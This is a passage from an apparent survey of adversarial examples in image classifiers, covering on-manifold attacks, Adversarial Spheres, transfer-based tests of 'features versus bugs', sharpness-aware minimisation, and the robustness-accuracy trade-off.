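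Attacks confined to the manifold must change an input more than unrestricted attacks do, and much of this gap follows from the number of dimensions. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, confining the attack to the manifold would multiply the required distance by about 7 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. The measured factor was larger than this on CIFAR-10, but similar or smaller on MNIST and ImageNet, where unrestricted attacks also lay more along the manifold than random changes would. These results fit networks that are about as sensitive off the manifold as on it, and give little support to the claim that training creates unusually steep gradients off the manifold. Still, a network that responded only to changes along the manifold would be several times harder to attack.

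Whether such a network would be as accurate depends on what the autoencoder leaves out. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a picture and its rebuilt copy, while an attack needed to move a picture only about 0.3. Fine texture that the autoencoder fails to reproduce counts as "off the manifold" in this experiment, even if it varies among real pictures and helps to identify the object. Springer and colleagues think fragile features respond to this kind of detail.

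### Errors on the data distribution itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples on the data distribution, whereas in all the accounts above the attacked input lies where ordinary data do not. Their dataset, often called Adversarial Spheres, consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point belongs to.

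Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, after which it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the result is always a possible data point with the same correct label. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error this attack found was 0.18 away on average. The two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, so the errors were much nearer than other data.

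Errors can be so rare and yet so close to everything because of the shape of high-dimensional spheres, where nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Suppose all the errors form a cap around one pole. A cap that holds even a tiny share of the sphere's area must reach almost to the equator, so it comes close to most points. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that no other set of the same size would be further from the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this theorem to estimate the greatest possible average distance for an error rate μ in n dimensions:

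$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

Boundary tilting does not explain this case, since a sphere has the same variance in every direction and so has no flat ones to tilt towards. Gilmer and colleagues show what happens instead with a simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid:

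$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the zᵢ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and the αᵢ depend on the network's weights. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 αᵢ were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A typical point has only a small part of its length in each direction, so the effects of αᵢ that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker looks for a point that lies mostly along directions whose αᵢ are outside the range.

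These adversarial examples are on the distribution. They are ordinary mistakes, too rare to show up in a random test set, and removing them would make the network slightly more accurate, so they are not evidence that accuracy needs vulnerability. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the ellipsoid network unlimited new training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

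Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the training points covered the spheres too thinly. On their densely sampled circles, networks classified points on the manifold correctly and made errors off it. The two results are compatible because sparse data can lead to errors on the manifold, while directions in which the data do not vary can lead to errors off it even when the data are dense. Networks trained on photographs may well make both kinds of error.

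The limit on distance matters less for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contained 1% of the data and was at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness at the same accuracy. They also constructed a set of errors along a low-variance direction, which contained 0.01% of the data and was at an average distance of 0.084. So a network can have errors very close to most digits and lose almost no accuracy, if the errors lie in a direction along which the digits hardly vary.

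### From possible bugs to trained networks

The two-point classifier proves that a vulnerability can be irrelevant to accuracy. To conclude the same about trained image classifiers, one would also need to show that training leaves them sensitive to useless directions and that standard attacks mainly exploit those directions.

The circles experiment supports the first of these conditions, at least for small networks and coordinates that are always zero. The house-number result qualifies it. Tanay and colleagues had trained that network with strong weight decay. Before they tampered with it, successful attacks were about 22 times larger than afterward, and some of the attacked pictures looked like the target digit. A network may therefore be able to have far more useless sensitivity, without losing accuracy, than careful training leaves.

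The second condition conflicts with the above-chance results for D_det, unless the new networks were copying the old network's boundary, as proposed in the dimpled manifold model. By contrast, a new network trained on Nakkiran's constructed bugs learned nothing useful. But even if an attack contains some predictive patterns, most of its effect could come from useless ones, and the new network's accuracy doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from each.

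Recent measurements confirm that networks respond strongly far from natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They collected samples by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network was confident, then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ along the samples' principal components:

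$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal along all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a class. CLIP gave similar results, even when the text it had to match was random letters.

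Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every picture, so an attacker only ever needs a small change to reach it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. The link to attacks on photographs is less direct than these figures suggest. The samples started as noise, which varies in every direction, and they will still vary in nearly all directions if a small change is enough to make the network confident. In the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to connect dimension with distance, the squared distance to the set falls from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, but changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it only 1.7. The correlation across networks also doesn't show whether the extra dimensions contribute to standard accuracy.

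*GeoDetect* (2026) examines attacked photographs more directly, in CLIP and similar models. It reports that the final activations for attacked pictures have a larger share of their strength in directions that clean pictures rarely use. Part of the attack's effect is therefore in those directions, but a rarely used direction might still help with a few unusual pictures, as x₂ did in the modified example.

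*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the image manifold, and closer still when the training attacks are stronger. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The feature hypothesis predicts the same change, because a network that has stopped using fragile patterns can be fooled only through visible ones. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the lost sensitivity had helped the network classify ordinary pictures.

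Another possible test is to try a perturbation on networks that were not used to make it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) claims that the parts of an attack that lie off the data manifold depend on peculiarities of the attacked network and do not fool other networks. The paper makes this claim to motivate a new attack method, and the claim still needs independent measurement.

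## Using transfer between models to tell the two kinds apart

Suppose a developer trains the same network five times on the same pictures, starting from different random weights each time. A perturbation that alters a pattern in the data should fool most of the copies. But one that exploits an accident in a single copy's weights, like the useless weight of 99 in the two-point classifier, should fool only that copy.

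In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found a link between transfer and predictive patterns. They trained networks of five designs on D_det, the dataset of pictures they had altered to attack a ResNet-50, with labels shifted by a fixed rule. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from D_det. Five designs are a small sample, and similarity to the ResNet-50 might explain both how much a design learned and how often the attacks fooled it.

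### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran approached the link from the other side, by building attacks that do not transfer and checking whether a network could learn from them. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more copies from different random weights. For a picture x with the true class y and the target class t, his attack lowers

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

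where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten copies. Lowering L(f, x, t) makes f more confident in the target class, and lowering the sum keeps the copies confident in the true class. Apart from this loss, the attack is ordinary PGD. Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, then repeated the D_det experiment with each kind of perturbation.

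| Attack | Gets the target class from the attacked network | Gets the target class from a new copy | Accuracy after training on the attacks, correct labels | Accuracy after training on the attacks, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
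| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on the non-transferring attacks learned only the visible objects, so it called most dogs frogs, as its training labels did.

That 2.5% does not quite prove that the perturbations lack features of the target class. The sum over the copies also rewards changes that make the copies more likely to classify the picture as a dog. In D_det the dog is labelled frog, so training on these changes would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures even if some frog features were present. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with random target labels as well, which avoids this problem because dog features then don't predict any label. Accuracy was 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The non-transferring perturbations therefore contain almost no information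 about the target class that a new network can use.

Nakkiran concluded that whether an adversarial example is a feature or a bug depends on how the attacker looks for it. Ordinary PGD finds features, but his attack found bugs within a budget of 8/255 for 98.6% of pictures.

### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset, called adversarial squares, to show that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture starts as all white (every pixel at +1) or all black (every pixel at −1). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. A simple rule based on average brightness separates white from black even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

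He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Any two white pictures differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel, and about 500 white pictures in the dataset are mislabelled as black. A network that fits all the labels therefore has to change its answer between white pictures that are this close together. Without the pixel noise, all white pictures would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label. Nakkiran found that the vulnerability requires both pixel noise and label noise.

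Memorising wrong labels doesn't help a network classify new pictures, so the vulnerability it causes here isn't needed for accuracy. Label noise is also a plausible source of bugs in real datasets, but the squares experiment doesn't show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from it.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples too. They argued that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because an attacker could still use the features. They added Nakkiran's non-transferring dataset to their comparison of five network designs, and it fell on the same trend line, with hardly any transfer or learning. They took this as further evidence that attacks transfer because they alter predictive patterns.

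The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how often an ordinary attack uses features and how often it uses bugs.

### A measure based on copies of the network

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this for individual attacked pictures. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies with the same design and training procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four copies' class probabilities for each picture and compared the averages before and after the attack.

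To compare two lists of probabilities, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. Its usual definition is

$$JS(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where k runs over the classes. The distance is zero when the lists are identical and greatest when they have no class in common. Networks that give more confident answers produce larger distances between any two classes, so Crawford and colleagues divided by a typical value:

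$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here f̃ is the average output of the copies, x_src is the original picture, and x_adv is the attacked one. The number ρ is the average distance between ordinary pictures of the original class and those of the class that the attack produces.

If an attack makes one network classify a dog as a cat, a value near 1 means that the copies' answers changed as much as they would between a real dog and a real cat. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack altered features of the data. A value near 0 means that the copies' answers hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug.

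A simplified case with two classes illustrates the values in between. Suppose the copies assign a 99% probability of "dog" to an ordinary dog image and a 1% probability of "dog" to an ordinary cat image.

| Probability of "dog" after the attack | Normalised distance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 97% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 1 |

Crawford and colleagues report the share of attacks with values below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. In this example, an attack that leaves the copies 90% sure of the dog is above all three cut-offs, although it has clearly failed to transfer. So a low value is good evidence that an attack is specific to one network, but a value just above the cut-offs is not evidence that the attack uses a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a spectrum.

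### How the mix changes with the budget

Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran 100-step PGD attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class and counted only those that changed the network's answer. They used a budget of 8/255 for adversarial training.

| Training | Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks below 0.05 | Successful attacks below 0.10 |
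|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs by the 0.05 cut-off, but almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, and that PGD mostly alters features once the budget is large enough. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the share below the cut-off also fell, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

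The number of bugs rose at first, even though their share of the successful attacks fell. At 1/255, the attack lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, so it succeeded on about 28% of the test pictures, and about 14% of all test pictures had values below 0.05. At 3/255, it succeeded on about 90% of them, and about 29% of all test pictures had values below 0.05. The number of bugs fell only above 3/255.

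The measure also describes only which weakness PGD ends up using, so the 0.1% at 8/255 doesn't mean that the bugs have gone. An attacker with that budget can still make any change that a budget of 1/255 allows. Nakkiran's attacks succeeded on nearly every picture at 8/255 because he searched for changes that did not affect the copies.

Larger attacks may also transfer more because the decision boundaries of different models are close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances between these boundaries. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, an attack had to move a picture an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64 to cross the attacked network's boundary. The other network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from that point, so an attack of size 5 would usually cross both. The boundaries were also close together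 in random directions. A large attack may therefore fool the copies by going far past the first boundary, even if its direction has little to do with the class.

A large perturbation can also damage the picture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that at 16/255, an attack that aims for any wrong answer may fool many models without exploiting a weakness they share, and they recommend a budget of 4/255 for such tests. Crawford and colleagues aimed for particular classes, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. But the distance they measure increases whenever the copies' answers change, even if the copies do not choose the target class.

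Both kinds of attack needed much larger perturbations to succeed against the adversarially trained network. With perturbations of up to 8/255, attacks succeeded on about 26% of test pictures, and about 7% of all test pictures had values below 0.05. Adversarial training therefore made bugs harder to reach but did not remove them all.

### Random changes to the attacked picture

Crawford and colleagues also looked for a sign of bugs that does not depend on other networks. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the pictures and varied their colours, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. If an attack alters those features, its effect should also survive when the attacked picture is changed in these ways.

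They made one set of attacked pictures with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, which produces attacks that don't transfer. Both used a limit of 16/255. They then applied the same random changes to both sets. Of the PGD pictures, 95.1% still produced the target class and 4.5% went back to the original class. Of the non-transferring pictures, 3.9% still produced the target class and 85.7% went back to the original class.

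The difference is large, but some of it may come from how Nakkiran's method works. Its loss rewards changes that make the copies more confident in the original class, and these changes may also help the attacked network return to that class. Ordinary PGD, without this term, pushes the picture as far as it can towards the target, which could make its effect more stable. Crawford and colleagues tested only attacks built not to transfer, so their result does not establish that the low-scoring PGD attacks at 1/255 are equally unstable.

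Plots of the loss around individual attacked pictures showed a similar contrast. Around a bug, the loss for the target class was low only in a small region, so a small random change could raise it sharply. Around an attack with a high distance, the loss was about as flat as around an ordinary picture.

### Removing bugs but keeping the features

The narrow spots suggested a way to remove bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change to the weights themselves:

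$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|v\|\le r} L(x,y;\,w+v)\right]$$

Here w is the network's weights, v is a change to them, and r is the largest change allowed. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the change is to the weights instead of the picture.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training (2024)* proposed that the two methods have similar effects, hypothesising that sharpness-aware minimization, like adversarial training, makes a network rely more on robust features. It analysed a simple model with one robust but imperfect feature and many fragile ones, and used the weight on the robust feature as an indicator of robustness.

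Crawford and colleagues found a different explanation. On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the share of successful attacks below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2% at a budget of 1/255, and from 32.3% to 8.0% at 3/255. At 1/255, 27.8% were still below 0.10, so some attacks had moved only just past the cut-off. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%.

If the SAM network's standard accuracy was also about 94%, the fall in bugs accounts for nearly all of this gain. Attacks below 0.05 would have dropped from about 14% of all test pictures to about 1%, while attacks above 0.05 would have stayed between 13% and 14%.

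Crawford and colleagues tested whether the features had become more robust by measuring the smallest perturbation that alters them. They computed the attack's gradients from the four copies only, so that the attack could use only weaknesses the copies shared, and recorded how large the perturbation had to be to make the network itself misclassify. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 (about 3/255) with both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. On SVHN, SAM lowered the size slightly, from 0.021 to 0.019. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before.

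This is some of the best evidence that networks do not need all of their vulnerability. The earlier study found that SAM made networks more robust to small attacks without reducing standard accuracy, which would be surprising if accuracy depended on the bugs. But the benefit is small once attacks are large enough to change the features, because an attack that would have used a bug can use a feature instead. At an attack size of 3/255, SAM raised robust accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and at 5/255 it made no difference.

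### Why the robust dataset gives only weak robustness

Bugs might also have explained why a network trained on the robust dataset is much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to build that dataset. Perhaps the new network had learned robust features from the dataset but still had bugs.

Crawford and colleagues tested this by attacking the new network and applying their measure to the attacks. At 8/255, only 6.4% of successful attacks scored below 0.05, and 9.6% scored below 0.10. Most attacks also changed the copies' predictions, so bugs could not explain most of the gap.

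Crawford and colleagues then built a second-order robust dataset by matching activations again, using the network trained on the robust dataset. A ship altered to match a dog's activations still looked mostly like a ship, as it does with an ordinary network, so the new network had evidently learned non-robust features again. They judged this by looking at the pictures, which shows what kind of features the network uses but not how many.

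Their explanation relies on entanglement. An ordinarily trained network can learn the texture of a dog's nose from a picture, even if the network that supplied the activations responded to the whole head. The features a network learns therefore depend on the training method as well as the dataset.

### Shared accidents and unshared features

The method's main limit is that it counts an accident shared by all the copies as a feature. Crawford and colleagues' copies had the same design, training procedure and training pictures, so any flaw that these reliably produce would appear in every copy. For example, if the training set contained mislabelled pictures, all the copies might memorise them and develop similar weak points nearby. Copies could also share interference if they pack their features into a layer in a similar way.

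Defending models against attacks can give them more shared weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks (2025)* reports that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer more widely than attacks built on ordinary ones, and attributes this to their use of recognisable visual features. Wang and colleagues found that two adversarially trained models with different designs can share more weaknesses than an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one with the same design. The models may have learned the same robust features, or the same training method may have left them with the same flaws.

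Wang and colleagues also studied purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. At a budget of 4/255, attacks built on one purifier got past others 80.4% of the time on average. Every purifier fed the same classifier, so even an accident in that classifier's weights could have contributed to the transfer. Wang and colleagues point out that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, because attacks built on weak purifiers often failed against stronger ones.

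The opposite error is also possible, because an attack on a real feature may not transfer if other models have not learned that feature. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with handwritten 3s and 7s. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every picture so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

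The product of the two pixels now predicts the digit perfectly. The quadratic classifier learned this pattern, but the linear one couldn't, because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself. Reversing the sign of the pattern fooled the quadratic classifier but not the linear one. The usual attacks on the linear classifier also no longer fooled the quadratic one. The pattern would look like a bug by the transfer test, even though it predicts the digit perfectly.

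Using copies with the same design makes this error less likely but does not rule it out, since two copies may still learn different fragile details. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives, so testing on more varied models may make a pattern that all supervised copies use look like a bug.

Transfer is an even less reliable test for attacks on a network's internal activations. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that give the same output for every picture but represent it differently inside. For a picture x, the first network has H activations φ(x) and output weights w, so its output is w·φ(x). The second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotation cancels out in the output, so any attack on the pixels affects both networks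 equally.

An attacker who instead adds δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the other's by w·Qδ. For the best attack of a given ℓ2 size, δ points along w, and the ratio of the two effects is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

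With 512 activations, the attack's effect on the other network is only about 3.5% of its original effect, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Attacks on the pixels transferred between them, but attacks on the activations mostly did not, except for some in the first layer. An attack on activations can therefore fail to transfer even when both networks have the same weakness. To use transfer as a test inside the network, an experimenter would first have to match the directions in one network's activations to those in the other's.

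## What robustness costs in standard accuracy

If a network relies on fragile patterns, training it to ignore them should make it worse at classifying ordinary pictures. Adversarial training usually does lower standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each network with its training budget.

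| Budget | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.20%, and standard accuracy was 12.6 percentage points lower at the largest budget. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked pictures only partly reversed this drop. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

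The loss of standard accuracy under adversarial training could mean that high accuracy requires fragile patterns, or only that adversarial training is an inefficient way to make a network robust. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss may be inevitable, and constructed a dataset on which no training method can avoid it.

### A dataset in which robustness must cost accuracy

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong and usually equals the label. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution whose mean η is only slightly on the label's side of zero:

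$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose p is 0.95 and η is 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and any one of them has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average is much more reliable, because the random variation mostly cancels out. Multiplied by the label, the average has a mean of η and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations above zero. A classifier that takes the sign of the average is therefore right with probability

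$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta}{1/\sqrt{d}}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η (0.06 in this example) can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. This moves the expected value of their average from η to −η, and the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−3), about 0.13%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

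Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can escape this conflict. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have a robust accuracy of at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95%, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures.

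The proof compares ordinary examples with attacked ones. In 95% of ordinary examples, the strong feature and the weak features indicate the same label. In the other 5% they conflict, and the weak features indicate the correct label. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class, so the 95% become conflicting examples in which the strong feature indicates the correct label. A classifier cannot distinguish these from the ordinary conflicting examples, which have the opposite label, so it is right on them only as often as it is wrong on the ordinary ones. If its standard accuracy is 99%, it is wrong on at most a fifth of the ordinary conflicting examples. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked 95%, or 19% of all attacked examples.

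For this dataset, the theorem establishes the strongest sense in which accuracy could need vulnerability, because the limit applies to every possible classifier, however much data it learns from. It depends on three premises:

- The strong feature is wrong on some examples, and no other robust feature corrects it. A second robust feature that supplied the missing information would remove the conflict.
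- The attacker's budget is large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. With a budget of η/3, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time.
- The classes overlap. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the digit, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold. When they ran ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that these classifiers gained accuracy from pixels that made them less robust, but it may not extend to deep networks, which can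 combine pixels into robust features that a linear classifier cannot represent.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label.

If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by giving each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, it is still less than r from the set of dogs and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

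The table gives the smallest distances found. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. The last column shows the smaller distance divided by twice the budget, so a value above 1 means the distance is large enough for the argument.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair of training pictures | Closest test and training picture | Distance relative to twice the budget |
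|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues concluded from the distances between images of different classes that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 means only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by about 54 steps out of 255. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by that much in at least one value, even if both show dogs.

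The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest two examples with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart, while the attacker can move an example by only 0.06. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that dataset. The distributions of the two classes overlap, but the sampled examples are far apart because there are so few of them in so many dimensions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions. They expect close pictures from different classes to be too rare to matter in test sets, but close examples are just as rare in the artificial dataset, and accuracy and robustness still conflict there.

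Even if the classes are truly separate, training may not find the classifier in the proof. That classifier needs the set of all possible dog pictures to calculate the distance to the nearest one. A developer has only the training pictures, and a new picture of a dog may be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. Yang and colleagues also constructed neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that training can find one from a limited sample.

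### The evidence from human vision

Human vision is a more convincing example of an accurate and robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) concludes from this that an unavoidable trade-off is not a promising explanation for the poor results of current robust networks.

Tsipras and colleagues had already replied to this argument in 2018. On some benchmarks, people are less accurate than networks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can reach human accuracy, but not that it can match the best networks. They added that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may still depend on fragile patterns and lose accuracy without them.

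The reply explains only a loss of accuracy above the human level. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study in which people correctly classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with AutoAttack. The best robust networks score well below this. The participants' errors came from pictures that the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this benchmark.

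Robust networks also don't seem to have learned the same categories as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

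Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the choices that involved it. The average had to be 50%, because on every picture one of the two classifiers agreed with the person and the other disagreed. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was closer to human judgement than the others. A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training has therefore not reproduced the classifier that the argument from human vision shows to exist.

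### Robust classifiers that need more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can require far more training data than learning an ordinary one. Prach and Lampert describe a case from Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which the data follow normal distributions in d dimensions. A single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for robustness under the ℓ∞ norm grows almost as fast as √d.

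Prach and Lampert constructed a dataset with a much larger gap. Every coordinate of an example except the last is +1 or −1 at random. A fixed, randomly chosen rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is a small number, such as 0.01 or −0.01, whose sign always matches the label.

An ordinary classifier can use the sign of the last coordinate and be right every time. An attacker can erase that coordinate, but a classifier that knows the rule can still find the label from the other coordinates, because small changes cannot turn +1 into −1. The rule is hard to learn, however. With 23 coordinates, the other 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. When the last coordinate is erased, a learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

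CIFAR-10 has a less extreme form of the same structure. Prach and Lampert applied principal component analysis to its pictures, then trained networks on only some of the resulting directions:

- Without the 512 directions of greatest variance, the pictures kept only about 2% of their variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy.
- The 1,024 directions of lowest variance hold 0.02% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on them reached about 39%.
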